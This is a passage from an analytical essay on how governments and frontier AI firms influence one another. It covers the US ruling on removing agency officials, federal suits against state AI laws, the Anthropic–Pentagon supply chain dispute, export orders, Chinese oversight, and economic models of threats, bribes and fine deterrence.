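Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that agency officials must answer to the president because they use his power rather than their own. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Congress had limited the dismissal of such officials for generations and that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports.

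The ruling affects AI developers because the FTC can sue them for misleading customers. Suppose three commissioners want to sue a developer over false safety claims and the president opposes the case. Before the ruling, he had to persuade them or wait for their terms to end. Now he can fire them, and because they know this, they may drop the case before he says anything. He can also push the commission to pursue a company he dislikes.

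The ruling's effect on regulatory capture is less clear. Stigler's theory of capture applied to independent commissions too, and a president who answers to voters might overrule a commission that had grown too close to an industry. But a president close to the industry could push a commission to favor it. In either case, the FTC's policy on AI will probably change more from one election to the next.

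Congress can also control agencies through their budgets, though this is slower. An agency can enforce a law only if it can pay investigators and engineers, so legislators can weaken enforcement by cutting its budget, without repealing the law.

### The December 2025 order and the states

A president cannot fire a state's attorney general or repeal its laws, so Trump's December 2025 order relied on lawsuits and the threat to withhold broadband money. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up a Justice Department task force on 9 January 2026. It targets state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.

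Even with the task force in place, companies must obey a state law until a court blocks it. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department identifies a law and refers it to the Justice Department, which then sues to have a court block it. The Commerce Department was due to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's AI Act was the only state law the order named.

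xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case about two weeks later. The Act required companies to prevent their AI systems from discriminating, even unintentionally, but made an exception for some measures meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department argued that both the requirement and the exception violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it.

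Colorado legislators replaced the Act in May. They were already trying to amend and delay it before xAI sued, and Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* attributes the suit to growing concern that they might not finish in time. The federal intervention therefore probably sped up a change that was already likely, and may have made the new law less strict.

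The equal protection argument would be hard to use against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require disclosure. The Justice Department would need a different theory, for example that the laws burden trade between states or force companies to speak. But even a weak lawsuit can influence legislators, because the state has to pay to defend the law and cannot be sure of winning.

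### American pressure on European regulators

Trump has no authority over the European Commission, so he has to threaten to restrict something Europeans want, usually access to the American market. In February 2025 he told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American companies. In a joint trade statement with the United States that August, the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the US and promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The EU made no specific promise about the AI Act or its two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

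The United States kept pushing the EU for further changes to its digital rules. In November the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to such changes. In December the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative then named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions they opposed. One of the five was Thierry Breton, who had promoted both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as a European commissioner.

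Breton had left the Commission in 2024, so a visa ban could not change his decisions there. It could still be a warning to current officials, much as the super PAC spending against Alex Bores may have been a warning to other legislators.

The EU made changes that suited Washington, but each had other causes. Several European governments had opposed network usage fees long before the trade talks. European companies and governments had asked for the kind of delay that the Omnibus brought. In February 2025 the Commission also dropped a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation in Paris that week, but the Commission prepares its annual programme over months, so his speech cannot have been the cause. Earlier American complaints might have contributed.

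The EU kept enforcing its rules against individual companies despite American pressure. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, although the EU's trade commissioner had delayed the decision for several days, according to press reports. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also stayed in force. American pressure seems to have been most effective where Europeans already disagreed, and to have affected the timing of decisions more than their content.

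### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

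Anthropic's terms let military users use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human making the decision. Both prohibitions were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

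In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance law did not account for how much AI could infer about people from their data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

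When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

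Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

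Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March under separate statutes. The next morning the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Michael had also written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth also had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

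The other case went to the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the second statute go there. In April the court refused to suspend that designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

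On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, but the split vote also makes a rehearing more likely.

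### Why two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
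| Must they have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to select bombing targets and openly tells the Pentagon so. Lin would not call this a supply chain risk under § 3252, because Congress wrote that law to address hidden sabotage by an enemy. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision, would call it a risk under § 4713, because the developer has changed what the product can do. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252.

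Katsas's reading covers many ordinary products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could now designate a software company because the company can send updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a similar reason, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Her reading fits the purpose of a law on supply chain security better, but Katsas's is a better fit for the phrase "any person", which Congress could have replaced with "an adversary" if it had wanted a narrower law.

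The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a main reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit attributed it to a contract dispute. Michael's memo contains support for both views, with complaints about Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

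Lin gave weight to the timing because the government had praised Anthropic for two years while the same limits were in place, then acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit also considered those years, but reasoned that a government bent on punishing Amodei's opinions would have acted earlier. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin had to explain a ban on all federal use and on contractors' private dealings, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about military purchasing, which a contract dispute can explain more easily.

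They also differed on how much the Pentagon had to justify its fears. During the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings its users cannot inspect. Unpredictability is a good reason to test all suppliers' models carefully, but it does not explain why the Pentagon should exclude only one of them.

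The Pentagon's best argument was about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can reasonably want to know before an operation that a model will do what she asks. The Pentagon could have met this concern by not renewing Anthropic's contract, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

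### Did the punishment change what Anthropic did?

The threats did not win the Pentagon the terms it wanted. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during negotiations in 2025, before Hegseth made any threat, and kept the remaining two after he carried out his threat. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Michael was still complaining on CNBC that the company's terms ruled out weapons development.

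The punishment was still expensive. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from clients connected to the Defense Department, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, but the government did not dispute them.

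Investors were less worried. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from much of the harm during those months, so the valuation doesn't show that the company would have survived the original ban equally well. A smaller firm with mostly military customers might have given in within days.

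The dispute may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage experts from speaking about AI's dangers. Some executives may have softened their own contracts to avoid being treated as Anthropic was.

The government's threat to punish Anthropic was less convincing because its agencies were using the company's models. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks collapsed. In April 2026 the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's best product.

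### Slowing releases and restricting foreign access

No federal law requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model. The government can ask for a delay, and a firm that wants contracts or goodwill may agree. Anthropic briefed several agencies before it offered Mythos to anyone outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. Lin's order describes the limited release that followed as Anthropic's own initiative, so it would be wrong to count the limits as a government restriction without evidence that officials demanded them.

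The Defense Production Act may give the government a legal basis for compelling AI firms to act. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Hegseth threatened to go much further by forcing a company to supply its product without its own safeguards. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act permits this.

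The government has stronger powers over foreign access, as shown by the June 2026 licensing order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Export licences are normally based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict technology exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia in 2022 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

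A developer that sends a copy of a model abroad is clearly exporting it, but export law is harder to apply when the model stays on an American server and foreigners use it over the internet. In past guidance, the Commerce Department told cloud companies that renting computing power to a foreign customer was not in itself an export. A firm could use that guidance to challenge an order that covers online access. However, the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A developer that cannot check every user's nationality may therefore find it safest to switch a model off for everyone, including Americans.

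Anthropic won part of its case in San Francisco under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law that lets companies challenge unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A firm that objects to an export order would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims, or argue that the department had exceeded its powers. A president who wanted to pressure a developer would thus face fewer legal obstacles using an export licence than using a supply chain designation.

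A president can also loosen export controls. Biden's last export rule, in January 2025, would have required licences to send the most capable closed models to many countries. The Trump administration, which had the same legal powers, abandoned the rule that May and approved sales of H200 chips to China in December.

### China's closer control

Chinese developers need the state's cooperation before they release a chatbot to the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must also follow the state's rules on political content. Chinese developers risk losing their market if they release a model before settling disputes with regulators, as American developers can.

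The state also intervenes in how firms build their models. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The government wanted companies to use Chinese chips instead, which would help domestic manufacturers and make the country less dependent on American chips.

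This is clearer evidence of influence than most of the American cases, because the companies had already shown what they would have done without the instruction. But the account relies on unnamed sources, because the regulator did not publish its instruction. Unlike Anthropic, ByteDance and Alibaba did not go to court, and a Chinese company would have little hope of defeating a national security decision in China's courts.

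Chinese firms can still influence the rules that govern them. The first draft of the 2023 rules, published that April, would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Under the final version, companies only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and models used only for research or internally were exempt. Officials wanted a strong domestic AI industry, so they had a reason to listen when companies told them the draft was unworkable.

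## How does the firms' influence differ from the influence of states?

A frontier AI firm and a president can both get a regulator to drop a rule. The firm relies on what officials need from it, such as its models, its investment or its knowledge of how the models work, while the president has legal authority that courts and police will enforce. The table compares a firm with a democratic government.

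| | Frontier AI firm | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Source of influence | Officials' need for its products, investment and information | Legal authority |
| Instruments | Lobbying, campaign money, jobs, lawsuits, withdrawal of a service | Dismissal, budgets, licences, contracts, tariffs, prosecution |
| Speed | Hours to withdraw a service, months or years to change a law | Hours to issue an order, months or years to change a law |
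| Visibility | Mostly private, apart from lobbying and donations that the law makes public | Laws and lawsuits are public, but private warnings to officials are not |
| Geographical reach | Wherever it has customers | Its own territory, plus companies and countries that depend on it |
| Who can remove the people in charge | Directors and shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes | Voters and legislators |
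| Remedy for a regulator or citizen | Change supplier, or sue over a broken contract or law | Sue over a breach of rights or an abuse of power |

Firms' products reach countries where their home governments have no authority. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires, reports that Indonesia's immigration service runs on Amazon's cloud and that Amazon claimed in 2020 to host more than 6,000 government agencies. *The Silicon Valley Effect*, a law article, argues that the largest AI companies also shape other countries' laws and international treaties to protect their business.

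Governments can use the same companies to exert influence beyond their borders. A developer may follow EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. A US government order to an American developer can cut off a user in Jakarta from the developer's products.

### Removal and remedies

Voters can remove a president who bullies regulators, although they may have to wait four years. Only directors and shareholders can remove the head of a company, and many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 10% of the shares and each of hers carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, she has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others, so she keeps her job even if all of them want her to go. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind. Atal and colleagues argue that such founders can pursue political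 aims at the expense of profit.

A board may find its chief executive hard to remove even when no founder controls the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The remedies differ even more. Someone the US government punishes for speaking out can sue under the Constitution, as Anthropic did with partial success. But the constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, not companies. A legislator who loses her seat after a super PAC attacks her, or an agency that loses access to a model, has no such claim. They would have to show that the company broke a contract or statute.

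The Pentagon faced this problem in 2022, when Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Atal and colleagues, Musk cut off the army's access to thwart a planned counteroffensive, and a senior Pentagon official recalled that the Pentagon could not "hold him in breach of contract". Musk has disputed one such account, saying that Starlink was never active in the area near Crimea. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for the service, which gave it terms to enforce.

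An agency does have one defence against a firm that it lacks against a president, which is to find another supplier.

### How a threat makes a reward cheaper

Colombian drug cartels used to offer judges *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) turns this offer into a general model of political influence, in which the threat can be violence, a smear campaign, hostile advertising or a malicious lawsuit.

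An official earns a salary w. A group wants a favour that would cost her c, which covers her guilt, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers her a bribe b if she agrees and threatens her with harm p if she refuses. She agrees if

w + b − c ≥ w − p

She keeps her salary either way, so w cancels out and the condition becomes b ≥ c − p. Each dollar of credible threat therefore reduces the bribe the group must pay by a dollar.

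Suppose the official earns $150,000 and the favour would cost her the equivalent of $60,000. A group that can only bribe has to pay her $60,000, which leaves her no better or worse off than before. If the group can also threaten her with a lawsuit that would cost her $40,000, it needs to offer only $20,000. She then ends up with $110,000 whether she accepts ($150,000 + $20,000 − $60,000) or refuses ($150,000 − $40,000), which is $40,000 less than she would have without the threat.

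This is why threats deter able people from public office. Someone who could earn $130,000 in a private company would take a public job worth $150,000 but not one worth $110,000. If private pay reflects ability, as Dal Bó and colleagues assume, the public ends up with a less able official. Bribes alone do not have this effect, because they compensate the official for any loss she suffers by granting the favour.

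Threats also make influence worthwhile for groups with less at stake. Suppose that one official in ten will refuse any offer and the lawsuit would cost the group $50,000. With bribes alone, the favour has to be worth at least $60,000 to the group. With the threat, out of every ten officials, the group pays nine $20,000 each and sues the tenth, at an average cost of $23,000 per official. It gets the favour nine times in ten, so the favour has to be worth only about $25,600.

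A group rarely has to carry out a threat that officials believe. In 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. But the model assumes that officials believe the threat. Once an official has refused, carrying out the threat costs the group money and no longer wins the favour, so a group without a reputation to protect might not follow through. The model also leaves out people who would accept a lower income because they want to serve the public.

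Higher salaries can attract better officials, but they can also lead to more violence against them. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and that criminal groups then used more violence against them. The simple model cannot explain this, because salary does not affect the official's choice. An extended version, in which corrupt officials lose their salaries if caught, fits the finding better. A well-paid official then has more to lose by accepting the group's offer, so the group has to offer her more or threaten her with something worse.

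Dal Bó and colleagues also use the extended version to study legal immunity for officials. In 2002 the head of Argentina's central bank, Mario Blejer, wanted immunity for its directors because banks could easily start legal actions against their regulators. He resigned after Congress refused. In the model, immunity reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones, because it mostly protects honest officials there, but it mostly protects corrupt officials where courts work well.

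A model without threats can also predict a great deal of corruption. Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Corporations and Regulators*, calculate when a payment t leaves both a company and a regulator better off:

ΔB > t > ΔC

B is what a favourable decision is worth to the company, C is what it costs the regulator, and Δ is how much the payment raises the chance of that decision. If the decision is worth $50 million to the company and costs the regulator $2 million, and a payment makes it 10 percentage points more likely, any payment between $200,000 and $5 million benefits both. Albino and colleagues conclude that capture is likely to be widespread, because companies can gain billions while an official seldom risks more than a few million.

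That conclusion is too strong for AI laws. The firms lost the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws despite having billions at stake. A company that wants a statute has to win over many legislators, and each of them risks more when the public is watching. Albino and colleagues themselves expect less capture where the harm is easy to see, as with contaminated food, than in complicated financial rules. By that reasoning, a clause on how to count training operations is easier to capture because it is more like a financial rule.

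### Who can threaten an AI regulator?

Most of the rewards that AI firms offer are legal, such as campaign donations and well-paid jobs. The same calculation applies as for a bribe, but c is usually smaller because the official has less to fear from exposure.

Firms can threaten legislators more easily than they can threaten appointed officials. A super PAC that already has $100 million can credibly threaten to spend some of it against whoever writes the next strict AI bill. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores made that threat more credible. However, Dal Bó and colleagues point out that an attack can also backfire by making its target look honest.

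A member of the Federal Trade Commission never stands for election, so advertisements matter less to her. A firm can sue the commission, but government lawyers will defend the case at no cost to her. A firm can also decline to hire her later, denying her a reward she might have hoped for. The president's threat is much stronger, since he can now fire her without giving a reason. Congress can cut her agency's budget, although she would share that harm with all her colleagues.

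A developer's main threat to Britain's AI Security Institute is to stop cooperating with its tests. EU officials can demand access by law, so they have more to fear from the US government than from developers. It can threaten tariffs against their countries or bar them from entering the United States, as it barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

No AI firm can lawfully arrest an official or dismiss her from a government post, but a firm with allies in the White House may be able to get her dismissed. If the official in the example above believes the firm could do this, it can influence her with a smaller reward, even if it never mentions the president.

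### Do firms and states weaken each other?

Much writing about technology companies describes a contest in which governments lose whatever power the companies gain. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that firms and states can each strengthen or weaken the other. That gives four kinds of relationship, and they illustrate each with a case:

- **A firm weakens a state.** Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election.
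- **A state weakens a firm.** The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators fine large online platforms up to 6% of their annual turnover.
- **A firm strengthens a state.** The Chinese developer DeepSeek censors its models' answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and Chinese surveillance systems use its technology.
- **A state strengthens a firm.** Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure.

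In the last two cases, both sides gained. DeepSeek's models help the Chinese government, and the company gains from their use in hundreds of products and government services. Stargate's backers won the president's support, and he could present their data centres as proof of American leadership.

The Meta case is a weaker example of a firm undermining a state because it was Russia that interfered, using Meta's platforms. The case is as much about two rival states as about a state and a company. Meta also caused trouble for Russia, where Facebook and Instagram carried dissent until the government banned them in 2022.

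Different parts of government within one country can also disagree about AI rules. Trump's December 2025 order strengthened AI firms and the federal government and weakened Colorado and California. A firm fighting one part of government may have the support of another, as xAI did in Colorado.

Still, firms and governments compete over who makes particular decisions. The Pentagon and Anthropic both gained when the military began using Claude, but they could not both have the final say on its use in autonomous weapons. Cooperation can make such a dispute more serious, because each side has more to lose by giving way.

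Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power, so their framework cannot show which side gains more from a deal. It also covers only immediate effects. A government that buys a surveillance system gains power over its citizens at first but may later depend on the company that maintains the system, in which case the same purchase would belong under two of the framework's headings.

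### Who has the final say?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks power is moving from governments to companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he argues that the most important divide in AI may be between the public and private sectors, rather than between America and China or rich and poor countries. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. About 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry, up from 20% two decades ago. Governments that want to regulate AI therefore have to compete with the firms for people who understand it.

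The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, make a similar claim about world politics. According to Chatham House, they argue that the world is now "technopolar", meaning that power depends on control of computing capacity, algorithms and data as well as territory and money. The Starlink case is good evidence for this view, because one company's control of a network mattered on a battlefield.

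A case from June 2026 suggests that AI firms do not have the final say, because they cannot refuse costly government orders without suffering for it. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government told it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic argued that the security problem behind the order was limited and comparable to flaws in other companies' models, but it complied. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic promised stronger safeguards and early government access to future models.

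This episode supports the opposite view, that states keep final authority through law and force. The history of the East India Company, with which Chesterman compares today's technology companies, also supports it. The company had its own army and, by his account, controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. The British government took over its rule in India in 1858, but that was 85 years after Parliament passed its first major law to control the company.

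In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) gives more weight to the powers states still have over markets, chips and the firms themselves. He warns that these powers depend on who is in office, citing the fate of Biden's export rule for closed models. Meanwhile, companies still decide what to build, how quickly and with which safeguards.

It is also unclear how much of the new American oversight is compulsory. Fried writes that an executive order of June 2026 requires developers to give the government early access to new models, but Chesterman describes the government's pre-release scrutiny as voluntary. If Chesterman is right, the government's control depends partly on the firms' wish to stay on good terms with it.

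Most governments have much less control than the US government does. A French government advisory council called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", according to Fried. France could not prevent or end the suspension. The claim that states make the final decision is therefore most convincing for the United States and China, which have authority over their own developers.

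Even in those countries, a government might not dare to enforce an order against a firm it needs. The June suspension was a fairly easy test because it lasted only weeks and users could switch to other companies' models. The claim would be in doubt if a firm openly defied a lawful order and the government backed down to protect the stock market or a military operation. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war while it was supposed to be phasing the models out, which suggests how that could happen.

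A third group of critics worries more about firms and governments acting together than about which would win such a fight. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that rivalry between nations helps AI firms present demands for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Officials who accept the firms' claim become their allies. The paper describes the firms as "too strategically important" to fail.

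Atal and colleagues give a more direct example. In early 2025 Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, while controlling companies with federal contracts. Court documents indicate that people linked to the team could read and change the code behind Treasury payments. Someone in that position can combine a company's money with a government's power to dismiss people. In the earlier example, a firm that could offer only rewards had to pay $60,000. If an ally in government supplied the $40,000 threat, the firm would have to pay only $20,000.

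Such an alliance would also weaken several of the checks in the table. An agency can normally turn to a court or legislature when a firm pressures it, and a firm can publicly criticise an abusive government. If the firm and the government are partners, neither has much reason to expose the other. This makes such an alliance the most serious of the three dangers, though not necessarily the most likely.

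Frequent and damaging disputes between firms and governments would count against this third view, and there have been several, including Anthropic's lawsuits and Musk's quarrel with Trump. Courts and legislators have also blocked some of what the administration and the industry wanted. It would be stronger evidence for an alliance if federal agencies regularly punished critical firms and excused friendly ones for the same conduct, because the firms' influence and the government's would then be hard to tell apart.

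## How well do penalties constrain frontier AI firms?

Governments can fine a firm that breaks a rule, order it to change its product, or shut it out of a market. These penalties constrain a frontier AI firm only if breaking the rule would leave it worse off on average. That depends on both the size of the penalty and how often officials catch and punish breaches.

### When does a fine deter a firm?

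The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as a choice like any other. (The essay first appeared in 1968.) People break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose a breach would earn a firm G, and there is a probability p that the firm will have to pay a fine F. On average the breach is worth G − pF, so a firm that cares only about its average profit obeys the law when

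pF > G

A fine deters a firm that weighs only expected gains and losses if pF > G, where p is the probability of being fined, F is the size of the fine and G is the gain from the breach. Halving p and doubling F leaves pF unchanged, but investigators and courts cost public money, while a fine costs little to collect. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to catch very few and fine them enormously. A government can't do this when a statute caps the fine. With F capped, p has to exceed G/F, and since p cannot exceed 1, no amount of enforcement will deter a breach worth more than the maximum fine.

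Judges have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Founders who have staked billions of dollars on an uncertain technology may like risk, and if they do, a government would deter them more by hiring investigators than by raising fines.

### The maximum fines

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets the EU's maximum penalty for developers of general-purpose models. *Article 99*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers banned uses of AI and other breaches. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of California's law. The figures for New York and Illinois come from summaries by two law firms, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to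 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| AI Act, banned uses | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
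| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

Whether a fine deters a firm depends on how the fine compares with what the firm gains from the breach. A firm with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, but the American fines could still deter some breaches. Suppose a developer would spend $200,000 of staff time writing one of the safety reports that SB 53 requires. A $1 million fine makes writing the report worthwhile if the chance of paying the fine is above 20%. Now suppose the developer has promised in its published safety framework to finish certain tests before it releases a model, and finishing them would delay $300 million of revenue by a month. Even if the delay cost only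 a tenth of that revenue, the developer would gain $30 million by skipping the tests, and a $1 million fine would not deter it, however likely the fine was.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The higher maximum would not have stopped the developer from skipping the tests either, but it would have mattered for breaches that benefit a developer moderately, such as leaving an embarrassing result out of a report.

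A developer's total penalty under SB 53 could exceed $1 million, because that limit applies to each violation and the law does not define how to count violations. If a developer ignored its framework for a year, a court might count one violation or many.

The European maximum is much higher. A firm with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If it puts the chance of paying that at 10%, the expected fine is $120 million, enough to deter the developer in the example from skipping its tests. But the Commission calculates the limit from turnover in the previous financial year, which helps firms that are growing fast. If turnover had been $10 billion that year, the maximum would be $300 million, and at a 10% chance of paying, the expected fine would only equal the $30 million gain from skipping the tests.

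A firm that breaks a rule may also lose more from cancelled contracts and lawsuits than it pays in fines. If an official finding that a developer lied about its safety tests would cost it $500 million in cancelled contracts, a 10% chance of such a finding costs it $50 million on average, on top of any fine. Shareholders of a listed company can also sue if false safety claims misled them. These losses make a small fine more effective, but only where customers and investors care about the breach, and they may not care about a late incident report.

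### Why the chance of paying is low

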